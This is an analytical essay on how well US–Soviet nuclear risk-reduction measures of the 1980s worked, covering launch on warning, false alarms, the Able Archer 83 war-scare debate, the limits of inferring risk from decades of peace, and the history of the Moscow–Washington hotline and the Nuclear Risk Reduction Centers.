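# How well Cold War nuclear risk reduction worked, and how fast institutions respond to catastrophic risk

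## The nuclear danger of the early 1980s and the measures taken against it

Between about 1979 and 1991, the United States and the Soviet Union built or rebuilt arrangements to make nuclear war less likely. They improved the emergency line between their capitals and opened two linked offices for exchanging notices of missile launches. They and the European states agreed to announce large military exercises in advance. The two countries signed treaties that removed thousands of weapons and let inspectors watch the removal. Each also worked on its own warheads and warning equipment. These were all forms of nuclear risk reduction, which means any measure meant to lower the chance of nuclear use, whether or not it reduces the number of weapons.

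*When Gorbachev and Reagan Tried to End the Nuclear Threat* (von Hippel, 2026) puts the combined stockpile of the United States and the Soviet Union at about 60,000 warheads in 1986, when it was at its peak, and that of the United States and Russia at about 8,000 in 2018. Nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945. That was already true in 1979, so the absence of nuclear war since then is not enough to show that the effort of the 1980s worked, and scholars still argue about the record.

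### How a nuclear war could start

Nuclear use is deliberate when a government decides on it with a correct understanding of what is happening, perhaps because it is losing a conventional war or thinks a first strike would leave the enemy too weak to reply. An inadvertent war is one that neither side planned and that starts from an accident, a false warning, a misreading or a loss of control. If a president fires because a radar shows an attack that does not exist, the war is still inadvertent because the decision rested on a false belief, even though the president may have followed the procedure exactly.

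One form of lost control that caused real worry was unauthorised use, in which somebody with access to a weapon fires it without an order. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, the secretary of the US Air Force assured President Kennedy that safety precautions on the first Minuteman missiles, then going into silos in Montana, meant that a launch would take hours. He was wrong, according to the National Security Archive (2019), a Washington research group that obtains and publishes declassified records, and crews could have launched the missiles at once. A veteran of the Soviet military-industrial administration told Podvig (2025, *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents*) that Soviet designers later set a target for the probability of an unauthorised launch, which was to be comparable to that of a catastrophic collision with a large asteroid.

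The distinctions matter because the remedies differ. For example, a better telephone line may prevent a misunderstanding but will not stop a leader who has decided on war.

### Minutes to decide

A strategic missile takes 15 to 30 minutes to reach its target, according to the Carnegie Endowment's *How to Avert a Nuclear War* (2015). An American satellite can detect the hot plume of a rising missile about one minute after launch, according to a 2020 timeline by the disarmament group Global Zero. By the early 1980s, such satellites gave the United States 25 to 30 minutes of warning of an attack by land-based missiles, compared with about 15 from the older northern radars, according to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012). The same source reports that one radar system gave three to seven minutes of warning of missiles fired from submarines near the American coast.

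The thirty minutes available had to cover more than the president's decision. Officers first had to judge whether the signal was real, reach the president and hold a conference. After the decision, somebody had to send a coded order, and launch crews had to decode it, check it and act. Analysts at the RAND Corporation estimated in 1975 that Minuteman missiles would reach high altitude about seven minutes after the president's decision. A study by the contractor McDonnell Douglas put the crews' part alone at 11 minutes, while Bruce Blair, a former launch officer who became the system's best-known critic, recalled that it took three at most. According to the former defense secretary Robert Gates, the president had three to seven minutes left to decide.

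A government that expects a nuclear attack can strike first, absorb the attack and retaliate with whatever survives, or launch on warning, which means firing after sensors detect an attack but before it lands. Missiles in silos are fixed targets, and launching them on warning was attractive because the incoming warheads would hit empty silos. Some American officials also thought that the possibility of such a launch would deter Moscow from attacking. The drawback, as Burr (2001) points out in *Launch on Warning*, is that missiles, unlike bombers, cannot be called back.

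The United States added such an option, called "launch under attack", to its nuclear war plan on 1 October 1979, despite objections within the government. Pentagon analysts had written the year before that a president could decide to retaliate within minutes, but that "he shouldn't, as a matter of policy, have to do so." William Odom, an officer on the White House staff, argued that the warning systems were "just not good enough" to base a launch on. President Reagan's 1981 directive on nuclear planning was more guarded than its critics assumed. Under it, the United States would not "rely on" launch on warning but would leave Soviet planners unsure what it would do.

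Soon afterwards, Odom woke his superior, the national security adviser Zbigniew Brzezinski, at three o'clock one night to report that about 250 Soviet missiles were in flight. He then called again to say there were 2,200. In Gates's retelling, Brzezinski was a minute away from calling President Carter when Odom called a third time to say that the other warning systems showed nothing. Accounts disagree about the date. The National Security Archive puts the calls on 9 November 1979, when software simulating an attack reached the live displays. Kimball (2019), of the Arms Control Association, puts them on 3 June 1980, during a later malfunction.

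Separate sensors exposed the error, which Carter's defense secretary, Harold Brown, took as proof that the safeguards worked. He told the president that people checking the data would prevent any irretrievable step. The political scientist Scott Sagan, however, argued that more nervous officers might have gone further if the same fault had coincided with a Soviet missile test or a political crisis. Another concern was how Soviet officers would interpret American precautions. In November 1979, ten fighters and the president's airborne command post took off. When reporters asked whether such an alert could trigger a matching one in Moscow and then further escalation, a Pentagon official could offer only the hope that Soviet safeguards were as good as American ones.

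It is doubtful that Soviet forces were on the same hair trigger as American ones, though many accounts say they were. Podvig holds that Soviet planners considered launch on warning around 1970 and rejected it, partly because their radars stood on Soviet territory and detected missiles too late. In his account, the leadership could respond to an alarm by sending a "preliminary command", which made a launch physically possible, but would normally wait to give the order to fire until nuclear explosions on Soviet soil confirmed the attack. Blair believed instead that launch on warning became central to Soviet plans as the sensors improved. The documents that would settle the matter are lacking. Podvig relies on a few well-placed participants, including the official whose handwritten notes he published through the Russian Nuclear Forces Project (2019), but he is specific about the steps and concedes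 that the system could technically have supported a launch on warning. If he is right, a false alarm in Moscow was less likely to lead to a launch than people usually suppose, though American officials could not count on that at the time.

### What each side feared

From the late 1960s, American planners worried that large Soviet missiles, each with several accurate warheads, might destroy most of the Minuteman force in its silos in a single strike. Carter learned from an intelligence report that as much as 70 percent of Soviet intercontinental missiles could be ready to launch in about three minutes. Many in Washington saw the Soviet modernisation of the 1970s as an attempt to gain a first-strike capability. Podvig argues that the Soviet Union had neither the means to carry out a first strike nor a plan for one.

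Soviet leaders feared a first strike too, especially one that would kill them before they could give an order. The American missiles due to arrive in Western Europe in late 1983 could reach Soviet territory quickly, and Soviet leaders thought Reagan's Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), a programme for shooting down missiles from space, could protect an attacker from retaliation. In June 1983 the Soviet leader Yuri Andropov warned the American envoy Averell Harriman of war through "miscalculation", according to notes released by the National Security Archive (2013). Soviet files published by the National Security Archive (2018) show that senior figures worried, to varying degrees, that NATO would use its exercises that autumn as cover for an attack, though historians dispute how close the two sides came to war (War on the Rocks, 2021).

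The two governments therefore wanted different things from risk reduction. Gottemoeller and Zhukov (2023), in *Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers*, observe that the American debate centred on war caused by misinterpretation or by a third party's actions, while Moscow was preoccupied with direct conflict and its own vulnerability. Neither side did much to reassure the other. The Soviet Union never explained its delayed-launch procedure to Washington, and when it pledged in 1982 not to use nuclear weapons first, few Americans believed it. American officials regarded Soviet uncertainty about launch on warning as useful. Uncertainty may make an adversary more careful, but it also makes a misjudgement more likely. Later agreements eased this conflict without removing it.

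### Three kinds of measure

Arms control means agreed limits on the number, type, testing or deployment of weapons. Under the 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, for example, the United States and the Soviet Union gave up all their land-based medium-range missiles and destroyed about 2,700 of them. Such a treaty needs verification, so that each side can check that the other is complying.

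A confidence-building measure is an agreed practice that makes military activity easier for other countries to interpret without limiting it. In 1988, for example, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to notify each other before test-firing long-range missiles, so that officers who saw a missile's plume would know it was a test. The agreement did not limit how many tests either country could conduct.

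A country can adopt some safety measures without negotiating with other countries. A coded lock on a warhead, for example, protects everybody by keeping the warhead from detonating unless someone enters the right code.

Each kind of measure has a weakness. Treaties can weaken the motive for a first strike, but they take years and either party can leave. Advance notice works only while the sender is honest, which a government preparing a surprise attack would not be. A lock does not reassure a rival who cannot see it. Some measures also belong to more than one kind. In the autumn of 1991, for example, the American and Soviet presidents pulled back thousands of short-range weapons through parallel announcements, without a treaty or inspections.

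### The order of events, 1962 to 1991

- October 1962: The Cuban missile crisis. Washington and Moscow come close to war, with messages between them taking hours.
- June 1963: The two governments agree on a direct teletype link, the hotline.
- 1971–1972: They promise to report nuclear accidents to each other, adopt rules for their navies at sea, and sign their first limits on strategic missiles and missile defences.
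- December 1979: Soviet troops enter Afghanistan. Détente, the easing of relations over the previous decade, breaks down.
- 1983: Reagan announces SDI in March. A Soviet fighter shoots down a Korean airliner on 1 September, a Soviet satellite system raises a false alarm on 26 September, and in November NATO rehearses nuclear release in the exercise Able Archer 83.
- November 1985: Reagan and the new Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, meet in Geneva.
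- 1986: In January Gorbachev proposes abolishing nuclear weapons by 2000. In September, in Stockholm, 35 states agree on notice and inspection of large exercises. In October the Reykjavik summit fails because Gorbachev makes deep cuts conditional on keeping SDI tests out of space for ten years, and Reagan refuses.
- 1987–1988: Agreements on the Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers (September 1987), the INF Treaty (December 1987) and notice of missile launches (May 1988).
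- July 1991: The Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START) sets a ceiling of 6,000 strategic warheads each. The withdrawals of short-range weapons follow in the autumn.

Nearly all the agreements came after the tension had begun to ease. In the worst years, the two governments agreed on little more than a technical upgrade of the hotline, in 1984.

### The Geneva statement

The Geneva summit was the first in six years. In their joint statement of 21 November 1985 (Reagan Library, 1985), Reagan and Gorbachev agreed that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought," the best-known sentence of the period. Reagan had already used the line in a radio address in April 1982, as von Hippel notes, but now a Soviet leader joined him in it. They also said that they wanted to prevent any war between their countries, nuclear or conventional, and that neither side would seek military superiority.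 People quote the promise about superiority less often, though it addressed the fears of Moscow and Washington more directly.

The sentence was a weak restraint because it set no limit and no inspector could check it. The launch-under-attack option stayed in the American war plan. Reagan and Gorbachev repeated the words in Washington in December 1987, and Presidents Biden and Putin reaffirmed them in June 2021, according to the Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung, a German political foundation. Russia launched its full-scale invasion of Ukraine eight months later.

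The more routine paragraphs of the statement had more practical effect. The leaders endorsed the principle of halving their nuclear arms and the idea of an interim agreement on intermediate-range missiles. They also called for an early and successful end to the Stockholm talks and asked experts to study centres for reducing nuclear risk. The Stockholm agreement, the agreement on the centres and the INF Treaty were all signed within about two years, while START took nearly six. Negotiators or members of Congress had started on most of these agreements before Geneva, so the summit is better seen as giving officials on both sides permission to finish them than as causing them.

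### Judging the measures

For each measure, we have to ask what it did, whether it lowered the risk of nuclear war, and how long it took. We can usually establish what a measure did from treaty texts and the recollections of the people who ran the systems, provided we distinguish the proposal from what governments eventually built.

The second is much harder. Gottemoeller and Zhukov, who think well of the centres, admit that the number of messages passing through them does not show that the danger fell, and that nuclear use is so rare that there is little to measure. Any assessment has to rely on more specific evidence of whether anyone used the channel in an emergency, whether the same fault recurred, and whether leaders' fears changed and their plans changed with them.

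The third question is about response time, the interval from a stated starting point to a working institution. It is the question that applies most readily to newer dangers, including artificial intelligence. The answer depends on the starting point chosen. The risk reduction centres began work in April 1988, and the wait for them is about twice as long if counted from 1983, when a Senate working group proposed them, as it is if counted from the Geneva summit of 1985.

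## How close war came in 1983, and whether a fall in risk can be measured

To judge whether the measures of the 1980s lowered the risk of nuclear war, we need to know roughly how high it was before. Much of the debate about that risk focuses on about ten days in November 1983, when NATO rehearsed the use of nuclear weapons in an exercise called Able Archer 83 and part of the Soviet air force went on alert. Some historians think the two alliances came close to catastrophe, while others think nobody important in Moscow expected an attack. The two camps rely largely on documents from opposite sides of the Iron Curtain, which partly explains why they disagree.

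### The exercise and the Soviet alert

Able Archer was the last part of Autumn Forge, NATO's yearly series of exercises. It was a command-post exercise, in which headquarters staff exchanged messages and practised decisions without moving armies. They rehearsed how commanders would ask political leaders for permission to use nuclear weapons and then pass the order down. In the 1983 scenario, Soviet forces had invaded Yugoslavia, Finland and Norway before crossing into West Germany with chemical weapons. NATO's commanders asked for "initial limited use of nuclear weapons" and launched the imaginary strike on 9 November, according to the National Security Archive (2016). When the enemy kept advancing, they launched a larger one.

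Even the dates of the Able Archer 83 exercise are disputed. In a letter reprinted as Unredacted's *War Scare* (2017), the researcher Nate Jones objected to the dates given by Gordon Barrass, a former member of Britain's Joint Intelligence Committee, which were 2 to 11 November. Barrass defended them in a reply, also published by Unredacted, but added that the fictional war began on 4 November and its nuclear part on 7 November.

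Soviet and East European intelligence services had watched earlier versions of the exercise without alarm, but the 1983 version had some new features. According to a British report of March 1984, quoted by the National Security Archive (2025), NATO had substantially changed its message formats. Forces also moved on paper from normal readiness through several stages to general alert, where they had started in earlier years. Jones, Blanton and Harper (2015), in *The 1983 War Scare Declassified and For Real*, add that some American aircraft taxied out of their hangars with realistic dummy warheads. Earlier in Autumn Forge, the United States had flown 19,000 soldiers to Europe on 170 flights under radio silence. As a precaution, the White House kept President Reagan, Vice President Bush and the Joint Chiefs of Staff out of the exercise so that it would look like a rehearsal.

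The fullest account of the Soviet reaction comes from Leonard Perroots, the general then in charge of intelligence for US air forces in Europe. He wrote it in January 1989, and State Department historians later printed it in an *Editorial Note* to their official collection of documents. On the evening of 2 November, Soviet fighter-bomber divisions in East Germany went on heightened alert. Their orders were to arm one squadron in each regiment and keep it ready to take off within 30 minutes. If every regiment obeyed, at least 108 aircraft were waiting with weapons loaded. One squadron asked to leave off its radar-jamming equipment because of an unexpected problem with weight and balance. Perroots's analysts concluded that the squadron was carrying a wartime load it had never carried before.

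Perroots's commander, General Billy Minter, asked whether he should raise the alert level of his own aircraft. Perroots advised him to watch and wait. A month later, Perroots read a report from the National Security Agency, which intercepts foreign communications, that the Soviet 4th Air Army had also gone on alert and that its measures "included preparations for immediate use of nuclear weapons." In 1989 he wrote that he was unsure what he would have advised had he known this at the time.

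Other Soviet steps came to light in 2015. Jones and colleagues list more than 36 reconnaissance flights, the movement of nuclear weapons by helicopter from storage sites to the units that would deliver them, and a halt to nearly all other military flying from 4 to 10 November. The Defense Intelligence Agency did not report the halt until a week after it began.

### What the president's advisers concluded

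As he retired, Perroots sent his account to several offices, including the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, a group of outsiders who advise the White House on intelligence. Its staff read hundreds of documents and interviewed more than 75 American and British officials. The board's report, *The Soviet "War Scare"* (1990), remained secret until October 2015.

The board believed that Soviet leaders thought an American first strike, perhaps under cover of an exercise, was becoming more likely. It wrote that Washington might have unintentionally put its relations with Moscow "on a hair trigger." Writers who quote that phrase often leave out the board's qualifications. The board said that Soviet military leaders "may have been seriously concerned" that Able Archer was cover for a real attack, but admitted that the depth of their concern was hard to gauge. It thought that some Soviet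 forces appeared to be preparing to pre-empt or answer a NATO strike, but did not claim that anyone in Moscow had decided on war.

The board relied on intercepted messages about Soviet forces and on a pattern of preparations over several years. The Soviet Union had recalled reservists, shortened the time its missile submarines needed to get ready, and stopped lending army trucks for the harvest. The board also drew on Oleg Gordievsky, who worked at the London station of the KGB, the Soviet intelligence service, and was spying for Britain. He described RYaN, a project named with a Russian abbreviation for "nuclear missile attack", which required KGB officers abroad to look for signs that the West was about to strike. Perroots stressed that Gordievsky had known nothing of the air force alert. Gordievsky's account and the intercepts are therefore separate evidence, although neither shows what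 the Soviet leadership believed.

Much of the report criticised American analysts. In May and August 1984, the intelligence agencies had told the president that Soviet leaders did not perceive "a genuine danger of imminent conflict." The board thought the agencies should have set out three explanations of the Soviet behaviour: propaganda, a power struggle in the Kremlin, and real fear. They should also have estimated how likely each was and how much harm would follow from wrongly dismissing it. Wrongly dismissing real fear would have been the most dangerous mistake even if it was the least likely explanation, which is a good argument for caution but not evidence that the fear was real.

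### The case that there was no war scare

In 2020 the historian Simon Miles argued in *The War Scare That Wasn't* that American officials had sincerely believed in a Soviet panic that never took place. He used East German and Czechoslovak archives, Soviet party records, and interviews with former Soviet officers. An East German military report had described Able Archer's script in advance, including the escalation to nuclear weapons, and explained that this served the exercise's aims and did not reflect NATO's view of the international situation. Czechoslovak military intelligence wrote barely more than a page about the exercise. A spy inside NATO headquarters for the Stasi, East Germany's security service, reported no sign of preparations for war. Soviet listening posts monitored the circuits on which NATO would send a nuclear release order, and a Soviet general staff officer said they expected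 to recognise a real one.

Miles gives most weight to the Politburo, the committee that ruled the Soviet Union. It held an emergency meeting the day after a Soviet fighter shot down the Korean airliner, but at its first meeting after Able Archer, on 15 November, it discussed only domestic business. Miles argues that Politburo members would have heard of any credible sign of attack, because a pre-emptive strike needed their involvement. Mikhail Gorbachev, then a member, later said the matter never reached them.

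He also doubts that project RYaN could have raised the alarm. Vladimir Kryuchkov, the head of KGB foreign intelligence, told East German colleagues in October 1983 that "the central and fundamental decisions" about the project "have yet to be taken". Its list of 292 warning signs, which included blood drives and the slaughter of livestock, was not final until 1986. Gordievsky claimed to have seen an urgent telegram on 8 or 9 November that linked an alert at American bases to preparations for a first strike, but nobody has found it in the archives. The KGB documents he brought out confirm that RYaN existed but do not connect it to Able Archer.

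Some of Miles's points are weaker. He dates the end of the Soviet alert to 9 November, the day the exercise moved to nuclear use, and argues that frightened commanders would not have relaxed then. But the board's account says the halt in flying lasted until 10 November, and Perroots recalled that photographs showed fully armed Soviet fighters on alert in East Germany on about 9 November. The interviews are also hard to interpret. A former deputy foreign minister said that Able Archer had never come to his attention, but according to the National Security Archive, Soviet analysts at the time knew the exercise as "Autumn Forge 83". Retired generals may also not want to admit that they panicked, and a defector may gain from saying he prevented a war.

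One Soviet document, however, is evidence of worry among professional officers, though not of an expectation that war was about to start. In February 1984 a Colonel Levadov wrote in a confidential journal of the Soviet General Staff that NATO's 1983 exercises had been so realistic that they were difficult to tell from preparations for a large attack. The National Security Archive has published his article. In a study in the same collection, the CIA could not determine how far the scare reflected "a real fear of imminent nuclear war." The State Department's historians also found the Soviet motives unclear. The department removed their note from the online volume in 2025, after the courts had upheld the CIA's refusal to release Perroots's original memorandum.

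Miles has the stronger argument about the Soviet leadership, since nobody has produced evidence that the Politburo expected an attack or considered striking first. But there is strong evidence that the Soviet air force went on an unusual alert that included nuclear preparations, and showing that the leaders were calm does not refute it. If the United States had responded with its own alert, Soviet commanders would have seen real preparations instead of simulated ones. We don't know how they would have reacted, and the General Staff and KGB files that might help are closed. The most plausible danger in 1983 was therefore a series of alerts and counter-alerts, several steps away from war, which stopped because Perroots did not escalate.

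### Why decades without war prove little

The absence of nuclear war since 1983 does not settle whether the risk fell, because peace was the likely outcome at a yearly risk of either 1 percent or half a percent. At 1 percent, the chance of getting through each year is 0.99, so the chance of getting through all 43 years from 1983 to 2026 is 0.99 multiplied by itself 43 times, or about 65 percent. At half a percent, it is about 81 percent.

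Dividing 0.806 by 0.649 gives 1.24. Someone who began by thinking the two risks equally likely should now favour the lower one by 1.24 to 1, which raises their confidence in it from 50 percent to about 55 percent. Reaching odds of 10 to 1 would take roughly 460 years of peace.

| Yearly risk of nuclear war | Chance of 43 years without one | Chance of at least one in the next 100 years |
|---|---|---|
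| 10% | 1% | almost 100% |
| 5% | 11% | 99% |
| 1% | 65% | 63% |
| 0.5% | 81% | 39% |
| 0.1% | 96% | 10% |

The absence of nuclear war since 1983 is strong evidence against a risk as high as 10 percent a year. It is little help in telling apart risks below about 1 percent, but those are the differences that matter to anyone planning for the next century. Scouras (2021) points out in *On Assessing the Risk of Nuclear War* that any constant risk above zero makes nuclear use almost certain if it lasts long enough.

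It is even harder to determine whether the risk fell. The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in 1949, and there was no nuclear war between it and the United States before 1983, and there has been none since. A constant risk of 0.5 percent a year since 1949 fits that record slightly better than a risk that fell from 1 percent a year to 0.5 percent when the new agreements took effect. The absence of war therefore cannot show whether the agreements halved the risk or had no effect.

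The calculation wrongly assumes that the risk is the same every year and that the years are independent. If nearly all the danger lies in rare crises, each with a 10 percent chance of ending in war, then two such crises since 1983 would also have left an 81 percent chance of peace, and we would learn almost nothing about the risk from the quiet years. Years also affect one another, since bad relations between governments can last for several years and a frightening year may make governments more careful.

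Another difficulty is that only survivors can look back. If a full-scale war would leave nobody to study it, anyone who examines the history will find no such war, whether the yearly risk was 0.5 percent or 5 percent. Some philosophers conclude that survival is therefore no evidence about the risk of such a war. Others reply that it is still some evidence of low risk, because we were more likely to survive if the risk was low. The problem is smaller for a limited war, which would leave many people to study it.

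### Other ways of estimating the risk

Counting wars is a poor way to measure the risk, so researchers have tried to estimate it from other evidence. Scouras, who edited a book for a Johns Hopkins University laboratory, considers the existing estimates "all of questionable validity" because they rest on intuition or very simple analysis.

One approach is to study a near miss, such as Able Archer. Case studies can show how a war might start, which helps people design safeguards, but they are poor at giving a probability, partly because we do not know how many near misses there have been. During the Cuban missile crisis, the captain of a Soviet submarine reportedly ordered his crew to prepare a nuclear torpedo, and another officer talked him out of it. The story became public only in 2002. There is also no agreed way to measure how close a near miss came to war. An alarm that officers correctly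 dismissed may show that the system was fragile or that its checks worked.

A second approach is to ask experts. In 2005 the office of Senator Richard Lugar asked about 80 specialists for the chance of a nuclear attack, including a terrorist one, anywhere in the world within ten years. Their answers averaged about 29 percent. No attack came, but the respondents were not clearly wrong, because an average of 29 percent made that the more likely outcome. In 2024 the Forecasting Research Institute, in *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?*, asked for the chance of a nuclear catastrophe that would kill more than ten million people by 2045. The median answer was about 5 percent among specialists and about 1 percent among forecasters with strong records on other questions. Spread evenly over the period, these figures come to about one chance in 400 and one in 2,000 per year. Neither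 group has had any practice at forecasting nuclear wars, and Scouras notes that people are generally bad at judging how uncertain their own estimates are.

Engineers who assess reactors or aircraft use a third approach. They break the accident down into the smaller failures that would have to occur together, estimate each one, and combine the results in a diagram called a fault tree. Martin Hellman, an electrical engineer at Stanford, applied a simple version to nuclear deterrence in *Risk Analysis of Nuclear Deterrence* (2008). He considered only one route to war, through a crisis like the one over Cuba:

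- Events that could set off such a crisis had occurred about three times in 50 years, or 6 percent a year.
- One in three had grown into a full crisis, which gives 2 percent a year.
- He put the chance that such a crisis would lead to the use of a nuclear weapon at 10 to 50 percent.
- He put the chance that this use would grow into full-scale war at 10 to 50 percent as well.

Multiplying these together gives between 0.02 and 0.5 percent a year. The top of the range is 25 times the bottom, and all of that spread comes from the last two steps, which have no historical record. The first two steps have a record, but it is so thin that one crisis more or less would change the result a great deal. The model also leaves out every other route to war, including a false alarm in an otherwise quiet year.

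In 2013 Anthony Barrett, Seth Baum and Kelly Hostetler built a more detailed fault tree for war caused by false alarms, in *Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War*. They could use published American data for the frequency of alarms. They also needed the chance that a leader would launch in response to one, which they couldn't estimate from past cases because no leader has ever done so.

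Such models are more useful for identifying which steps toward nuclear war a measure might affect than for estimating the total risk. A better hotline, for example, might reduce the chance that a crisis leads to nuclear use. If it halved that chance, Hellman's result would halve too, but evidence for the halving would have to come from outside the model.

Hellman's main proposal in 2008 was that respected scientific bodies should estimate how often deterrence is likely to fail. Scouras recounts that this eventually led Congress to commission a study from the US National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine, and he served on the study's committee. Its report, *Risk Analysis Methods for Nuclear War and Nuclear Terrorism*, came out in 2023. The committee examined the strengths and weaknesses of the methods and some of the assumptions behind American strategy, but did not give the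 failure rate Hellman had asked for. This was reasonable given how little the data can support. But without accepted figures for the risk today, or for 1983 and 1991, nobody can calculate how far it fell between those years.

### What can be observed instead

We can track conditions that should affect the risk of nuclear war, such as warning time, in place of the risk itself. Removing missiles that could arrive within minutes gives leaders longer to discover that an alarm is false. It does not prevent deliberate use, however, and missiles from submarines close to the coast can arrive just as quickly.

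Alert levels relate more closely to what went wrong in 1983, since forces at lower readiness need more steps before they can fire. But outsiders can misjudge them, as American intelligence did when it took a week to report that the Soviet aircraft had stopped flying. A low level in peacetime is also a poor guide to how quickly commanders would raise it in a crisis, or how the other side would interpret the change.

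The number of false alarms measures how well the warning equipment works. Governments do not disclose every false alarm, so a falling count may reflect secrecy as much as better equipment. Counting alarms also gives each one equal weight, although one during a confrontation is far more dangerous than ten in a calm year.

Notifications are the easiest to count, but a high count shows only that officials are following the procedure. Recipients may not have believed the notifications or changed what they did. In September 1983 East Germany's defence minister briefed his country's leader on the coming NATO exercise, and the Warsaw Pact's analysts knew its script in advance, but Soviet squadrons in East Germany still loaded their weapons.

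## Crisis communication: the hotline and the Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers

An officer who sees an unexpected missile on a screen has minutes to identify it, while the government that fired it already knows what it is. The United States and the Soviet Union set up two permanent channels that could share this information in time. The hotline, opened in 1963, connects the heads of government in emergencies. Staff at the two Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers (NRRCs), open since 1988, exchange notices of missile launches and other military activity.

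### A teletype line between two capitals

*The Soviet Use of the Moscow-Washington Hotline in the Six-Day War* (Simon and Simon, 2017) reports that the economist Thomas Schelling and Jess Gorkin, the editor of the magazine *Parade*, suggested a direct link between Washington and Moscow to American officials in 1958. Kennedy and the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev both showed interest, but talks in 1962 stalled. The Cuban missile crisis followed that October, and on the 27th Khrushchev broadcast a reply to Kennedy on Radio Moscow because a message through diplomatic channels would have taken too long.

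The two governments then moved quickly. According to *Nuclear Hotlines* (Miller, 2020), the United States made its new proposal on 12 December 1962, the Soviet Union accepted on 5 April 1963, and service began on 30 August. The response therefore took ten months from the crisis, or about five years from the first suggestion.

The hotline began as a teleprinter link, not the red telephone of popular imagination. Under the *Memorandum of Understanding* (1963) that created it, messages went by cable through London, Copenhagen, Stockholm and Helsinki, with a radio circuit through Tangier as a reserve. Each government wrote in its own language, so the United States gave Moscow four sets of English-language equipment and received four Russian sets in exchange. Each government encoded its messages and prepared the tapes for decoding them, which the receiving country's embassy delivered.

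The negotiators preferred printed messages to phone calls because a leader on the telephone might lose his temper, phrase something badly or be mistranslated. Printed messages also gave both sides time to think.

Schelling hoped that the hotline could also help leaders limit or end a war, but they could not count on it during a nuclear war. In 1983 a Harvard group warned that it might not survive "any but the most limited nuclear exchange", and the strategist Desmond Ball reached a similar conclusion in 1991.

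### The hotline in use

Simon and Simon count 11 known episodes in which either side used the hotline during the Cold War. The first and best documented was the June 1967 war between Israel, which the United States supported, and Egypt, Syria and Jordan, which the Soviet Union supported. President Johnson and the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, exchanged 19 messages in six days.

Some of the messages did what the hotline's designers had hoped. On 8 June Israeli forces attacked the American ship USS *Liberty*, and Johnson told Kosygin over the hotline before Kosygin had heard from anyone else. Kosygin passed the information to Egypt and told Johnson he had done so. The official American history printed with the memorandum credits the line with preventing a misunderstanding of American fleet movements.

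Two days later, with Israeli troops advancing into Syria, Kosygin sent an ultimatum over the same line. Unless the fighting stopped within hours, he wrote, the Soviet Union would take action, "including military", and the two powers might clash. Johnson ordered the US Sixth Fleet closer to the Syrian coast but made no threats in his written replies. He told Kosygin that Israel had accepted a ceasefire and did not intend to take Damascus. The two men exchanged six messages in a little over three hours, and the fighting ended that day.

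Miller concludes that the hotline intensified the crisis at that moment. This seems too harsh, since the Soviet government had already made a veiled threat in public the evening before. Kosygin could have sent his ultimatum by another route, and the hotline at least let Johnson answer him privately within hours. But Miller is right that leaders can send whatever they choose over the line. In his memoirs, Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser, described a hotline message during the India-Pakistan war of 1971 as a way "to keep up the pressure". President Carter said he had sent the toughest message of his presidency over the hotline after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan.

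The 1967 messages also show that a fast line cannot make up for slow governments. The Politburo seems to have settled the content of Kosygin's 6 June message in an overnight session that ended at about 03:00, but Moscow did not send it until 13:34. Johnson's reply arrived at 18:43 Moscow time, more than forty minutes after the two countries' ambassadors had started negotiating the same question at the United Nations.

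The hotline's speed also had a drawback. On 10 June the KGB told one of its officers to find out over lunch how Washington would react if Soviet forces intervened. The leaders had finished their exchange before he could report. Simon and Simon conclude that the hotline is a poor channel for negotiation, partly because slower conversations of that kind often produce information a leader needs.

By the late 1960s ordinary diplomatic communications were at least as fast as the hotline, yet leaders kept using it. *Trusting through the Moscow-Washington Hotline* (2020), a second article by Simon and Simon, suggests that they did so because choosing the hotline signals that the sender wants both leaders to act as if they trusted each other until the crisis ends. Simon and Simon expect this to work only if both leaders think they are in a crisis and the exchange stays private, and to matter most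 when the two have not built personal trust. The *Liberty* messages fit this idea well, but the ultimatum two days later does not. Simon and Simon had also found in 2017 that Moscow treated the hotline as one diplomatic tool among many. Kosygin even turned down Johnson's suggestion of yearly summits, saying that Johnson could use the hotline whenever he wanted to talk.

Egilsson (2003), in *The Origins, Use and Development of Hot Line Diplomacy*, is more sceptical and argues that governments have increasingly valued hotlines for prestige. Many governments have acquired one, and Miller's list includes lines from Moscow to Paris (1966) and London (1967), and from Washington to Beijing (1998).

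### A fax machine in the worst years

The 1984 hotline upgrade grew out of a study Congress had ordered on ways to reduce the risk of nuclear war. In May 1983 President Reagan took up the study's recommendation to add a facsimile machine. The US Department of State's narrative on the 1984 agreement lists four rounds of talks. The first was in Moscow in August 1983, shortly before a Soviet fighter shot down the Korean airliner, and the second was in Washington in January 1984, two months after Able Archer. The two sides signed the agreement on 17 July 1984, and the machines were working in 1986.

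Facsimile was faster than teletype and could carry maps and photographs. If the two sides disagreed about where a ship or an aircraft was, for example, a map might settle the question more quickly than a written description. Reagan called the agreement "a modest but positive step" when he announced it (Reagan Library, 1984). He had also proposed a direct link between the two militaries for technical information, but the agreement covered only the facsimile equipment.

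It took about three years to add a well-understood machine to a hotline that both governments already valued. But the talks survived the autumn of 1983, which suggests that technical work like this can continue when larger negotiations cannot.

### From a Senate working group to two offices

The idea of a permanent centre came from Congress. Sam Nunn, a Democrat, and John Warner, a Republican, led a Senate working group whose interim report in 1983 proposed centres to "maintain a 24 hour watch" on events that might lead to a nuclear incident. The staff would explain military activity that the other side could misread, stay in touch if terrorists obtained a nuclear weapon, and hold voluntary talks on nuclear doctrine and forces. In 1984 the two senators sponsored Senate Resolution 329, which urged Reagan to negotiate such centres with Moscow.

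Two members of the group, Blechman and Krepon (1986), added detail to the proposal in a report also titled *Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers*. They wanted the foreign and defence ministers to meet every year and set the centres' agenda, and suggested that officers from the other country's embassy might visit under escort. They acknowledged several risks, including that Moscow might use the centres to spread false information or collect intelligence, and they found Soviet commentators suspicious of American motives. Their main argument was that no office in either government had the prevention of accidental war as its only job, so officials kept putting it aside for more urgent business.

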